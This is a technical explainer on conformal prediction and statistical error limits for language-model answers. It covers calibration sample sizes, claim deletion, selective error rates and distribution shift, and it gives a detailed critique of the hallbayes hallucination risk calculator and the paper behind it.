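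The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. For one particular set of 500 questions, the actual coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 451 and 50. Its mean is 90.0% and its standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points, so most calibration sets give coverage between 87% and 93%, and nearly half give less than 90%. With 50 questions, the standard deviation is 4.1 points. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 questions for most purposes, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.9 points.

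A user who wants a guarantee for the calibration set in hand, rather than an average over calibration sets, can use the 462nd smallest score instead of the 451st. This gives at least 95% confidence that that calibration set provides 90% coverage or better. High coverage targets also need enough calibration questions. With fewer than 99, a 99% target requires a rank larger than the number of scores, so the only valid answer set is one that contains every possible answer.

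### Sets of options

Multiple-choice questions suit conformal prediction best, because the software can score every possible answer. The *Survey of Conformal Predictions for LLMs* credits Kumar and colleagues (2023) with first applying the method to these questions. If an interface doesn't return probabilities, the software can submit the same question about 30 times and use the frequency of each answer instead, as Su and colleagues did in 2024.

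A simple probability cut-off gives small sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates warn that it tends to cover hard kinds of question too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets reduce this problem by adding options from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a calibrated threshold. A hard question gets a larger set because its probability is spread over more options.

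In an experiment that the survey describes, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) asked models each question a second time with only the options in the set. This consistently improved accuracy, because models do better with fewer options. But ordinary scores often produced large sets, which eliminated few options. The second attempt also can't succeed if the right option isn't in the set, so when sets have exactly 90% coverage, the final accuracy can't exceed 90%.

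### Sampling until the set is large enough

A question such as "When is Kalai's birthday?" comes with no list of options. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that builds the set of answers by sampling from the model. The method rejects an answer if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to one already in the set. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough or it reaches a limit on the number of samples.

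Calibration determines the cut-offs for quality, similarity and stopping. The guarantee might be, for example, 95% confidence that the cut-offs chosen from the calibration data give a new set of answers at least a 90% chance of containing an acceptable one. The user decides what is acceptable. For chest X-ray reports, software can compare each draft's findings with a radiologist's. In the researchers' illustration, the first two drafts mention fluid and congestion that the patient doesn't have, and the third is acceptable. A doctor could not tell from the guarantee which of the three to use.

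Quach and colleagues tested the method on open questions, news summaries and radiology reports, and reached many of the coverage levels they wanted within the sampling limit. They couldn't reach every level, because the samples include a right answer only if the model produces one. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues note in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) that users often want 90% coverage from models whose accuracy after a few attempts is 60–70%.

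Their solution is to let the set include a special label, "everything else", for all the answers the model has not produced. This restores the guarantee, but a set with that label no longer narrows the answer to a short list. Suppose the samples contain the right answer to 70 of 100 questions. To cover 90 questions, the system must add "everything else" to at least 20 of the remaining 30 sets. Because it can't reliably identify those 30 questions, in practice it will add the label to other sets too.

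To use the label "everything else" sparingly, the software estimates how likely another sample is to give a new answer. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of samples whose answer occurred exactly once. It is 10% for the ten birthday answers that fell into groups of seven, two and one, and 100% for DeepSeek's three different dates. The software keeps sampling as long as another answer would lower this estimate enough to justify generating it. On three tasks and two models, Noorani and colleagues' method used "everything else" much less often than earlier methods did at the same coverage.

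If a model gives the same wrong date ten times, the Good–Turing estimate is zero. The guarantee accounts for such errors only on average, through the labelled calibration questions.

### Deleting claims

A long answer can be partly right, so the method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) removes only the doubtful claims. A language model splits the answer into claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. The method then deletes every claim that scores below a threshold, with the aim that at least 80% of the edited answers, for example, contain no false claims.

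Calibration works as before, with one number per answer. Suppose an answer makes five claims with these scores:

| Confidence score | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.6 | No |
| 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.2 | No |

The threshold must be just above 0.6 to remove both false claims, which also removes the true claim at 0.5. The number for this answer is 0.6, the highest score among its false claims. The software sorts these numbers for all the calibration answers and picks the threshold by the same rank formula, and the same proof applies.

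Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three sets: biographies, questions typed into Google, and mathematics problems. They labelled the claims by hand and scored each one by how often it recurred in five further answers. For biographies, deleting roughly half the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%. For the Google questions, deleting a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points, and for mathematics, deleting a tenth raised it by a similar amount.

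In one biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method removed his date and place of birth and his award nominations but kept his newspaper, books and teaching, so the answer was still useful. But the method also counts an answer with no claims left as correct, so a system could meet any target by deleting everything. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) therefore reports the average share of claims retained as well as coverage. This share depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones, which is why *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) treats the choice of scoring function as critical.

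The results also varied because there were so few prompts. Mohri and Hashimoto split each set of 50 in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The average result was close to the target, but the standard deviation was about 9 percentage points, partly because each test used only 25 answers.

Deletion works worse when claims depend on one another, because removing a step can make a proof useless even if every remaining statement is true. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, repeated the test with Llama 3.3 70B on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. Their version of the method, which deletes whole sentences, met its targets, but at mathematics targets of 60% and above it very often left solutions that no longer reached the correct final answer.

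Emmenegger and colleagues instead sample several complete answers and keep only those whose combined claim scores pass a calibrated threshold. If none pass, the system refuses to answer. It refused more often than the method of deleting claims, but when it did answer, its solutions were more often complete. For biographies, a judge model preferred heavily edited answers to refusals, so deletion had the better average rating when refusals were counted.

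### What coverage leaves open

Suppose a tool with 90% coverage returns a set of possible answers to each of 1,000 questions, and 100 of the sets omit the right answer. If 400 of the sets contain a single answer, users will probably treat those as ordinary answers. The guarantee allows 60 of the 100 errors to fall among these 400 sets, in which case users who act on single answers would be wrong 15% of the time. The error rate for the other 600 sets would be 6.7%. Some variation with set size is inevitable for multiple-choice questions, because a set that contains every option can't omit the right one.

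This matters for any tool that converts conformal sets into a confidence for one answer. In a common conversion described by Campos and colleagues, the confidence is the highest coverage level at which the set still contains only that answer. This conversion would give each of the 400 single answers a confidence of at least 90%, yet 15% of them are wrong. To detect the problem, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for each set size, which here would show 85% for single-answer sets.

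Average coverage can also hide differences between groups, as it did for women and men in the cardiovascular screening study. Reaching the target in every group requires a separate threshold for each, calculated from that group's calibration questions. Groups can also be defined by the correct answer, so that a tool that classifies medical reports reaches its target both for patients with cancer and for those without. Separate thresholds are each based on less data. If a tenth of 500 calibration questions come from one group, its threshold is based on only 50 questions, and its coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 points, compared with 1.3 for a threshold based on all 500.

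No method can usefully extend this guarantee to every individual question without further assumptions, as Vovk showed in 2012. If no two questions are exactly alike, the calibration set will almost never contain the new question, so the calibration data would be the same whether the right answer to that question was A or D. To guarantee 90% coverage whichever option is right, a method must therefore include every option at least 90% of the time. The resulting answer sets are no more useful than sets built from random scores.

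*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses part of the calibration data to train a model that predicts how strict the claim threshold should be for each prompt. The method then uses these predictions to rescale the claim scores and sets one common threshold on the rest of the data. This can make coverage more even between easy and hard prompts, but the formal guarantee still holds only on average over prompts.

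A coverage guarantee may apply to typical responses rather than correct ones, so users should also check what the sets are meant to contain. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calibrates without correctness labels by measuring how unusual each response is compared with the model's other responses. Its 90% coverage means that a new response will be typical of the model 90% of the time. If the model nearly always says that Kalai was born on 3 July, that date will be in the set whether or not it is correct. A further step links typicality to factual quality, but it needs reference answers for calibration.

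### Limiting errors among the answers given

Someone who wants single answers needs a limit on the selective error rate, which is the share of wrong answers among those the system gives. This rate is easily confused with the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. If a system answers 10 of 100 questions and gets 5 of them wrong, its selective error rate is 50%, although only 5% of all the questions received a wrong answer.

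The share of all questions answered wrongly is easier to control, because a stricter threshold can never increase it. Conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other kinds of error, uses this property. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 10% limit, it picks the loosest threshold at which the observed rate is at most 9.91%. This small margin guarantees a rate of at most 10% on average.

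A stricter threshold can increase the selective error rate. Suppose one of the 10 lowest-risk answers is wrong and the next 10 are all right. A threshold that keeps all 20 answers has an error rate of 5%, but a stricter one that keeps only the first 10 has an error rate of 10%. The proof for conformal risk control assumes this can't happen, so a guarantee usually relies on a confidence bound for the error rate instead.

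If the threshold is fixed in advance, a tester who finds no errors in 299 accepted answers can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 1%. This is because, if the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. To support a limit of 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 accepted answers without an error. As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free answers needed is 3 divided by the limit.

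Each error among the accepted answers raises the number of accepted answers the tester needs. For the 1% limit, that number is 473 with one error and 628 with two. Only accepted answers count, so if a system answers 62% of questions, as Alves and Vermeersch's classifier does, the tester would need about 480 labelled questions to obtain 299 accepted answers and about 4,800 to obtain 2,995.

These are minimum numbers, and a good system can easily fail the test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, 299 answers have only a 22% chance of containing no errors. Mistakes in the reference answers, like those in *ListQA*, make failure even more likely.

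### Choosing the threshold on the same data

The 95% confidence applies to one threshold that the tester chose without looking at the labels. Testers usually try many thresholds and keep one that gives good results, which may be partly due to luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 systems, each with a true error rate of 1%, on separate samples of 299 accepted answers. Each system has a 5% chance of showing no errors, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. When thresholds are tested on the same answers, the sets of accepted answers overlap, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

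The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of labelled answers and count errors on another. A tester who has only one set can instead divide the permitted 5% chance of a mistake by the number of thresholds tested. With 20 thresholds, each may have only a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly, and the number of error-free answers needed for the 1% limit rises from 299 to 597. Quach and colleagues also correct for multiple tests when they choose thresholds, using a framework called Learn then Test. When no threshold passes, the method returns no usable setting.

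Angelopoulos and Bates describe a way to test many thresholds without dividing the 5% chance of choosing a bad one among them. A bad threshold is one whose true error rate exceeds the limit. The tester lists the thresholds in advance from strictest to loosest, computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate for each, and stops at the first one whose bound exceeds the limit. The tester can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The first threshold tested must accept enough answers. For a 1% limit, a threshold that accepts only 100 answers fails even if all 100 are right.

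The search for a threshold must stop at the first one that fails. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes choosing the largest threshold whose upper bound on error meets the limit. If that search continues past failures, each looser threshold it tests is another opportunity for a false pass, and separate 95% bounds no longer guarantee the limit with 95% confidence.

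Even published guarantees have contained this mistake. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined their earlier method, LEC, which scans all the thresholds and picks the loosest one that passes a slightly corrected error count. They constructed a case with 25 independent calibration answers and a 20% limit, and an exact calculation gave a selective error rate of 20.8%. The excess is small, but it disproves the claim that the method always keeps the error rate within the limit.

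Their replacement, SC-D, first uses separate data to find a strict threshold whose error rate is safely below the limit. It then loosens that threshold, but only so far that the safety margin would offset the extra errors even if every newly accepted answer were wrong. The researchers compared the two methods on 100 random splits of each question set, again with a 20% limit:

| Questions | Model | LEC: answered | LEC: wrong | SC-D: answered | SC-D: wrong |
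|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0% | 16.0% | 77.5% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-32B | 99.9% | 4.7% | 99.9% | 4.7% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 20.2% | 39.0% | 10.4% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7% | 19.9% | 0.4% | 12.2% |

On CommonsenseQA, the model could have answered almost every question and stayed below the error limit, but SC-D withheld more than a fifth of its answers. On TriviaQA, the smaller model answered almost no questions. The guarantee has to hold in the worst case, and these question sets were much easier for the method than the worst case.

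The CommonsenseQA result also shows that a limit on the average error rate doesn't apply to the riskiest answers taken separately. Loosening the strict threshold added 10.3 answers per 100 questions, and 23% of those were wrong. The overall error rate stayed far below 20% because the other answers were wrong less often.

Learn then Test answered more questions than SC-D in 51 of 60 comparisons. Its guarantee is also more useful to someone with a single calibration set, because it holds with 95% confidence for the chosen threshold. SC-D's limit holds on average over the calibration sets the user might have drawn.

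## The hallucination risk calculator and its tests

Conformal methods need labelled answers to limit an error rate. In September 2025, Hassana Labs released hallbayes, a free tool that seemed to work without them. It takes a prompt, makes ordinary calls to an OpenAI model, and returns what its documentation called "a bounded hallucination risk" and a decision to answer or refuse.

The tool attracted attention quickly, with 1,602 stars on GitHub about five months after the project's creation, according to SourcePulse's profile, *hallbayes*. The profile also mentions formal certificates, intended for audits and compliance, that a system meets its agreed error limit. Some readers were sceptical from the start. In *Hallucination Risk Calculator*, an online discussion dated 9 September 2025, one commenter objected that neither the code nor the paper behind it showed any ability to predict hallucinations.

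### From a prompt to a decision

hallbayes doesn't compare the model's answer with a reference or a source. It measures how much the model's willingness to answer depends on the details in the prompt:

1. The software makes several weakened copies of the prompt. If the prompt contains evidence, the software erases it. If not, it masks names, numbers and titles, so that "Who won the 2019 Nobel Prize in Physics?" loses the year and the name of the prize.
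2. It sends the full prompt and the weakened copies to the model several times and records whether the model answers or refuses.
3. For each weakened copy, it estimates the probability of an answer, called the prior. It keeps both the average prior, q̄, and the lowest one, q_lo.
4. It calculates an "information budget", which is large if the model answers the full prompt much more readily than the weakened ones.
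5. It compares this budget with the budget needed for a target error rate, such as 5%, and recommends answering if the budget is large enough.

Suppose a model always gives a date when a user asks for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, but gives one only 10% of the time when the name is masked. The full prompt makes an answer ten times as likely, so the budget is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The calculation uses only whether the model gave a date, so the budget would be the same whether the date was right or wrong.

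### KL divergence, B2T, RoH and ISR

The formulas behind the decision come from *Predictable Compression Failures* (Chlon, Karim and colleagues, 2025). They use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which *ProbabilityBench* also uses to compare estimates with known probabilities. KL(p ‖ q) is the average extra log loss from predicting q when the true probability is p. It is zero when p and q are equal, and for a fixed p above zero it grows without limit as q approaches zero. Swapping p and q generally changes the value. For example, KL(0.95 ‖ 0.10) is 1.99 nats, but KL(0.10 ‖ 0.95) is 2.38 nats.

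The information budget, Δ, is an average of such divergences. In the paper's tests, each term compares a reference probability with the model's probability under one ordering of the evidence. The hallbayes software uses weakened prompts instead of orderings. It also caps each term so that a single probability near zero cannot dominate the average.

The calculator then uses three quantities to turn the budget into a decision. For a target error rate h*, the target success rate is p* = 1 − h*.

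- **Bits-to-Trust (B2T)** is the budget needed to reach the target: B2T = KL(p* ‖ q_lo). Despite the name, its unit is the nat.
- **Risk of Hallucination (RoH)** is 1 − p_max, where p_max is the highest success rate p for which KL(p ‖ q̄) is no larger than Δ.
- **The Information Sufficiency Ratio (ISR)** is the budget divided by the budget needed: ISR = Δ / B2T. The system answers if the ratio is at least 1 and abstains otherwise.

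B2T uses the lowest prior because a lower starting point requires a larger budget, which makes the decision more cautious. Chlon and colleagues give an example with a 5% error target and a budget of 2.0 nats. The paper lists the three values of B2T and the first two decisions, and the last row's ratio follows from the same formula:

| q_lo | B2T (nats) | ISR | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.519 | 0.57 | Abstain |
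| 0.10 | 1.994 | 1.00 | Answer |
| 0.30 | 0.963 | 2.08 | Answer |

If the average prior is 0.10, a budget of 2.0 nats gives a p_max of 0.951, so the RoH is 4.9%.

### Why the stated risk is a minimum

All this depends on a theorem that Chlon and colleagues call the Expectation-level Decompression Law (EDFL):

Δ ≥ KL(p ‖ q̄)

The proof combines two known facts. First, the average divergence from several predictions is at least as large as the divergence from their average. Second, merging outcomes into two groups, such as "success" and "failure", cannot increase a divergence. Chlon and colleagues acknowledge that the law follows immediately from these facts. The law is sound, but it does not support the way hallbayes uses it.

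The law sets an upper limit on the success rate. With a budget of 2.0 nats and an average prior of 0.10, the success rate can't exceed 95.1%, so the error rate can't be lower than 4.9%. RoH is therefore the smallest error rate compatible with the budget, but a user who sees a "risk bound" of 4.9% will probably think the error rate is at most 4.9%.

The formula shows how little a budget of 2.0 nats rules out. The figures below are not in the paper, except for the 95% row:

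| Success rate | Error rate | Budget required if q̄ = 0.10 (nats) | Possible with 2.0 nats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.11 | Yes |
| 10% | 90% | 0 | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | 0.51 | Yes |
| 95% | 5% | 1.99 | Yes |
| 99% | 1% | 2.22 | No |

Even a model that is always wrong satisfies the inequality. The inequality sets a minimum requirement for answering correctly, but meeting that requirement does not guarantee a correct answer.

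The decision rule has the same flaw. Chlon and colleagues describe B2T as the minimum budget for the target reliability. If all the priors are equal, and the budget and priors measure the right event, a ratio below 1 shows that the target is out of reach. If the priors differ, the target may still be possible, because B2T uses the lowest prior and the theorem uses the average. In the example above, a lowest prior of 0.02 gives a ratio of 0.57, but with an average prior of 0.10 the same budget allows a success rate of 95.1%. A ratio above 1 shows only that the theorem doesn't rule the target out, but the rule treats having enough information as sufficient for reliability.

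RoH also reaches exactly zero quite easily. A budget of ln(1/q̄) or more gives a success rate of 100%, and therefore a RoH of zero. For an average prior of 0.10, that threshold is 2.30 nats. The budget in the birthday example is exactly 2.30 nats, and the ratio is 2.30 / 1.99, or 1.15. By these formulas, the calculator would recommend answering and report a risk of zero even if the model made up the date.

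### Haystack's examples

deepset added the calculator to an experimental package for Haystack, its open-source software for building applications with language models. The documentation, deepset's *Generators*, describes the displayed risk as the "EDFL hallucination risk bound" and warns that the extra samples may add delay and cost.

A tutorial, deepset's *Calculating a Hallucination Score with the OpenAIChatGenerator*, prints results for GPT-4o. The model answered a question about the 2019 Nobel Prize in Physics first from memory and then with a press release naming the winners in the prompt. It also received a question about the 2022 prize, for which the supplied documents contained no answer:

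| Question | Evidence in the prompt | Budget (nats) | ISR | Stated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 prize | None | 8.21 | 4.33 | 0.000 | Answer |
| 2019 prize | Names of the winners | 12.00 | 6.33 | 0.541 | Answer |
| 2022 prize | Nothing about 2022 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.000 | Refuse |

GPT-4o named the right winners both times. Adding correct evidence raised the stated risk from 0% to 54%, although it also raised the budget and the ratio. The calculator recommended answering in both cases because its decision depends on the ratio, not the stated risk. A developer who ignored the decision and withheld every answer with a stated risk above 5% would have released the answer from memory and withheld the one with evidence. The result was the same when Haystack retrieved the press release itself.

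The RoH of 0.541 doesn't follow from the published formula. All the examples have a B2T of 1.8947 nats, which corresponds to a lowest prior of 1/9 if the target error rate is 5%. The average prior can't be lower than the lowest, so a success rate of 100% requires at most ln 9, or 2.20 nats. The budget was 12.00 nats, so the RoH should be zero. The result for the 2022 question doesn't follow from the formula either. With a budget of zero, the highest possible success rate equals the average prior, which is at least 1/9, so the RoH should be at most 0.889 instead of 1.000.

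One possible cause of the mismatch is that the software applied a minimum to the lowest prior but not to the average. The average prior could then be about 10⁻¹², which would produce both 0.541 and 1.000. SourcePulse mentions minimum values as a remedy when priors fall to zero. The tutorial doesn't print the average prior, and only the calculator's code could confirm this explanation.

If that explanation is correct, appropriate refusals would have raised the risk that the calculator reported. The prompt told GPT-4o to refuse if the evidence was insufficient, so a model that followed this instruction would refuse every copy from which the software had erased the evidence. Those refusals would push the average prior towards zero and the required budget far above 12 nats. If the measured budget was capped at 12 nats, as seems likely from the round figure, it could not rise to match.

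A few examples can't show whether the stated risks match observed error rates. deepset did not add the feature to Haystack's main software and has since archived the experimental package.

### The three experiments

ICML, a major machine-learning conference, accepted *Predictable Compression Failures* in 2026. The paper's experiments give a model a question with several passages of evidence and test what happens when the order or content of the passages changes. They do not use hallbayes's weakened prompts.

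The first experiment used 3,059 questions with 3 to 60 passages each. The questions came from four existing sets and a set of control questions with insufficient or outdated evidence. The researchers presented the passages in 16 orders. The models' probabilities changed with the order, and the variation grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages, as the paper's theory predicts. Averaging the probabilities over the orders reduced log loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2-7B and by 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

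Averaging probabilities can never give a higher log loss than the average log loss of the separate orderings, so only the size of this improvement is informative. The paper also reports better accuracy, which averaging does not guarantee. Order affected probabilities much less in larger models, with a fitted slope of 0.377 for Qwen2-7B and 0.0047 for Llama-3.3-70B. The first slope is hard to interpret because, if the logarithm is natural, going from 3 to 60 passages would add 1.13 to the average deviation of a probability, which is more than any probability can vary.

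In the second experiment, every question came with four passages, and the researchers randomly varied the number that supported the answer from zero to three. With three supporting passages instead of none, the answer rate rose by 37.5 percentage points and accuracy among attempted answers by 45.6 points. Hallucinations fell by 12.7 points for each nat of change in the budget. The budget changed by about 1.125 nats, which implies a total fall of about 14 points.

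This is good evidence that relevant passages reduce errors, because the researchers assigned the passages at random and kept their number constant. The experiment doesn't test whether an answer with a RoH of 5% is wrong 5% of the time. Chlon and colleagues describe B2T, RoH and ISR as decision rules rather than as what their main experiments validate.

The third experiment comes closest to a test of the decision rule. The researchers fine-tuned the model Gemma-2-9B on the four question sets, gave it 528 new questions with the evidence in six different orders, and applied the rule with a threshold of 1:

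| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | Near 0% | 0.0–0.7% |
| Abstention rate | 24.1% | 20.6–27.9% |
| Accuracy on attempted answers | 80.5% | 76.8–83.8% |

The first and third rows seem incompatible. An abstention rate of 24.1% means the system declined about 127 questions and answered about 401. If 80.5% of those answers were right, about 78 were wrong. But 0.0–0.7% is the interval a standard formula gives for zero hallucinations among 528 questions.

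A near-0% hallucination rate and a 19.5% selective error rate can both be true only if some wrong answers don't count as hallucinations. The paper uses "hallucination" for an attempted answer that fails a yes-or-no test of reliability, which depends on the application. The selective error rate is the share of attempted answers that were wrong, and it was almost four times the 5% target in the paper's examples. Anyone who read "near-0% hallucination" as "almost no wrong answers" would greatly overestimate the system's reliability.

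### The correct answer as an input

The third experiment has a more basic problem, which is that the software used the correct answers to decide which questions the model should answer. Computing the budget requires a reference probability that the outcome is correct, and the researchers obtained it from the labels. Each term of the budget is then −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct outcome under one ordering.

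Even with the answer key, the ratio is a poor measure of correctness. The following cases are not in the paper, but its formulas give these results for six orderings and a 5% target:

| Probability given to the correct outcome | Budget (nats) | B2T (nats) | ISR | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in all six orderings | 0.11 | 0.02 | 6.31 | Answer |
| 2% in all six orderings | 3.91 | 3.52 | 1.11 | Answer |
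| 100% in five orderings, 2% in one | 0.65 | 3.52 | 0.19 | Abstain |

In the second case, the model gives the wrong outcome a probability of 98% in every ordering, but the rule recommends answering. In the third case, the model gives the correct outcome a probability of 100% in five of the six orderings, but the rule recommends abstaining.

If all orderings give the same probability q, the budget is −ln q, which is the budget needed to reach a success rate of 100%. Reaching 95% from the same starting point always takes a smaller budget, so the ratio is above 1 for any q below 95%. The only exception is when q is under about 0.15%, where the paper's cap of 6 nats brings the ratio below 1.

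The rule therefore mainly detects disagreement among orderings. Disagreement can be a useful warning, as it is for estimators that compare repeated answers, but checking for it misses any error that the model makes in every ordering.

Chlon and colleagues anticipate the objection that their test is circular. Before scoring, they chose the orderings and the cap and fixed the threshold at 1, because the theory implies that value. They report 96.2% "boundary alignment", a measure of how well the threshold separates answering from abstaining, and argue that the 3.8% misalignment would be impossible if alignment were true by definition. Alignment stayed between 94.7% and 97.5% when they varied the number of orderings and the cap.

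Fixing the threshold in advance is good practice, but it doesn't make up for using the labels as an input. The misalignment shows that the rule doesn't simply reproduce the labels, but a calculation can use the labels and still make mistakes. Chlon and colleagues also say that their central results, from the first two experiments, do not depend on the three quantities. The circularity objection therefore doesn't apply to those results, but they also provide little evidence for the calculator.

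The paper states that the reference is unavailable before the model answers in many open-ended settings, and that its guarantees hold only relative to the chosen reference. The intended uses involve decisions that can be verified by other means, such as a database lookup, a set of rules, a software test or a human reviewer. If a database already gives the correct decision, though, a system can return that decision or compare the model's answer with it, so the information budget adds little.

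hallbayes avoids the need for a reference by using the model's own response to the full prompt. This makes the tool usable on any question, but it changes the event from "the answer is correct" to "the model answers". The 528-question test therefore doesn't validate the calculator that people downloaded in 2025, which uses different prompts, a different reference and a different event.

### How the claims changed

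The paper's earlier version, subtitled *Why Language Models Actually Hallucinate*, concluded that hallucinations are compression failures caused by too little information and arise "deterministically" when the budget falls below the law's threshold. It suggested refusing if the ratio is below 0.5, hedging if it is between 0.5 and 1, and answering if it is above 1. It left out comparisons with other detectors on the grounds that those detectors have a different goal.

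The ICML version of *Predictable Compression Failures* has a narrower subtitle, *Order Sensitivity and Information Budgeting for Evidence-Grounded Binary Adjudication*, and states that it is not a general benchmark of hallucination. The plain-language summary on the conference's website describes the goal as making checkable decisions more reliable, not solving hallucination in open-ended text. The first version also tested only yes-or-no decisions, so the later claims fit the experiments better.

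In the second experiment, the correlation between the number of supporting passages and the information budget changed sign between versions. The earlier version reported +0.80, which fits the idea that more evidence provides more information. The ICML version reports −0.80, meaning that the budget tended to be smaller when there were more supporting passages.

The new sign agrees with the formula, because supporting passages raise the probability q that the model assigns to the correct outcome, which lowers −ln q. But the sign conflicts with the name "information budget", because the budget was largest when the model had no supporting evidence and hallucinated most. The ratio of the budget to the required budget can still rise with more evidence, because the required budget falls too. For example, if q rises from 10% to 50% in every ordering, the budget falls from 2.30 to 0.69 nats, but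 the ratio rises from 1.15 to 1.40.

Another table, which lists example decisions, doesn't fit the formula that the ICML version gives for its experiments with labels. In both versions, the budget in this table rises from 0.83 to 2.95 nats as the average probability of success rises from 0 to 1. In the formula, however, −ln q is zero when every ordering gives the correct outcome a probability of 1.

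The calculator's connection to published theory has also weakened. Haystack cites a different paper as its basis, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues' *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025), which has since changed too. The current version is about whether a model can predict almost as well as an ideal Bayesian method even though the order of the examples affects its predictions. The main evidence comes from sequences of symbols and numbers. After 256 examples of zeros and ones, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss was only 0.020 bits per symbol higher than the ideal method's. This describes the model's average prediction quality and doesn't establish a limit on the risk that a particular answer is wrong.

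The GitHub page that once offered the calculator, leochlon's *hallbayes*, now offers Berry, a tool that helps coding assistants collect evidence and check their statements against it. Berry still includes a "detect_hallucination" function, but that function needs token probabilities, which some companies' interfaces don't return.

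## What happens when use differs from calibration

A conformal limit is based on labelled answers that testers collect before release, and it holds afterwards only if the model is used under the same conditions as in calibration. Conditions may differ because users ask different questions, the company runs the model with different settings, or prompts contain text that the calibration prompts lacked.

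The guarantee depends on the new score being equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. This holds if the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions and the same procedure scores them all. New kinds of question change the source, while new settings or extra text in the prompt change the procedure, because the model then gives the same right answers different scores even if users ask the calibration questions. Some ranks can then become more likely than others, so the guarantee may no longer hold, and coverage is whatever share of new scores falls at or below the old threshold.

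That share can take any value. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every calibration score is 0 and every new score is 1, so the threshold is 0 and no set contains the right answer. A change that lowers the scores raises coverage, and coverage barely changes if few scores cross the threshold.

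### New kinds of question

An error limit set on one kind of problem can fail badly on another. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* with CROP, a method that keeps only the beginning of a model's written reasoning. Software gives each step a risk score, and CROP keeps every step before the first one that scores above a threshold. It fails if the part it keeps contains a wrong step. Loosening the threshold can add steps but can't remove a mistake already in the kept part, so conformal risk control can hold the average failure rate to a limit, here 5%.

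In one example, a model had to calculate (9 + (9 + 7)) × ((9 × 1) × ((8 × 5) × 5)). It correctly reached 25 × 1,800 = 45,000, then multiplied by 9 once more. The faulty step scored 0.997, just above the threshold of 0.995, so CROP cut it. CROP kept correct steps that scored as high as 0.959. Whether a score is high enough for a step to be cut depends on the threshold, which depends on the problems used for calibration.

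When the calibration and test problems came from the same set, CROP's failure rate was between 4.3% and 5.1% on all six sets tested. The researchers then fitted the risk score and chose the threshold on arithmetic expressions like the one above, and applied both to GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The failure rate rose to 14.8%, almost three times the limit. When they calibrated on word problems and tested on arithmetic, it was 5.1%.

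The word problems had about twice the share of wrong steps (7.3% against 3.4%), which may explain part of the rise. If it explained all of it, a threshold set on the word problems should have been too strict for arithmetic, and the failure rate should have fallen well below 5%. It was 5.1%, and Cheung and colleagues point out that this figure carries no guarantee. Without labels for the new problems, nobody could have known that the limit would hold when the threshold moved from word problems to arithmetic but not the reverse.

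The risk score and the threshold both came from arithmetic rather than word problems, so the test doesn't separate their effects. But the guarantee holds for any risk score, so a threshold set on labelled word problems would have kept to the 5% limit even with a score trained on arithmetic.

The failure rate can also exceed the limit when the mix of the same problems changes. With each set's own threshold, CROP failed on 2.8% of solutions with two to five steps and on 9.7% of those with ten or more. Among the arithmetic problems, the rate was about 2% at the two lowest levels of difficulty and 7.3% at the highest. A service that calibrated on the full mix would exceed its limit if its users began submitting mainly problems that are difficult or need many steps.

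### Claims from a different model

Methods that delete doubtful claims from long answers are calibrated on claims, which depend on the model that wrote them as well as on the questions. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* compared two ways of calibrating such a filter. One used 50 labelled examples published by Mohri and Hashimoto, with claims written by GPT-4. The other used 50 questions from the same source as the test questions, answered by the same small open model as in the test. The test covered biographies, mathematics problems and questions typed into Google, and every answer came with a reference text.

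With the GPT-4 examples, the share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The shortfall was clearest for mathematics. Small shortfalls in this test are weak evidence of a real problem, because with 50 calibration examples and a 90% target, this share varies by about 4 points by chance.

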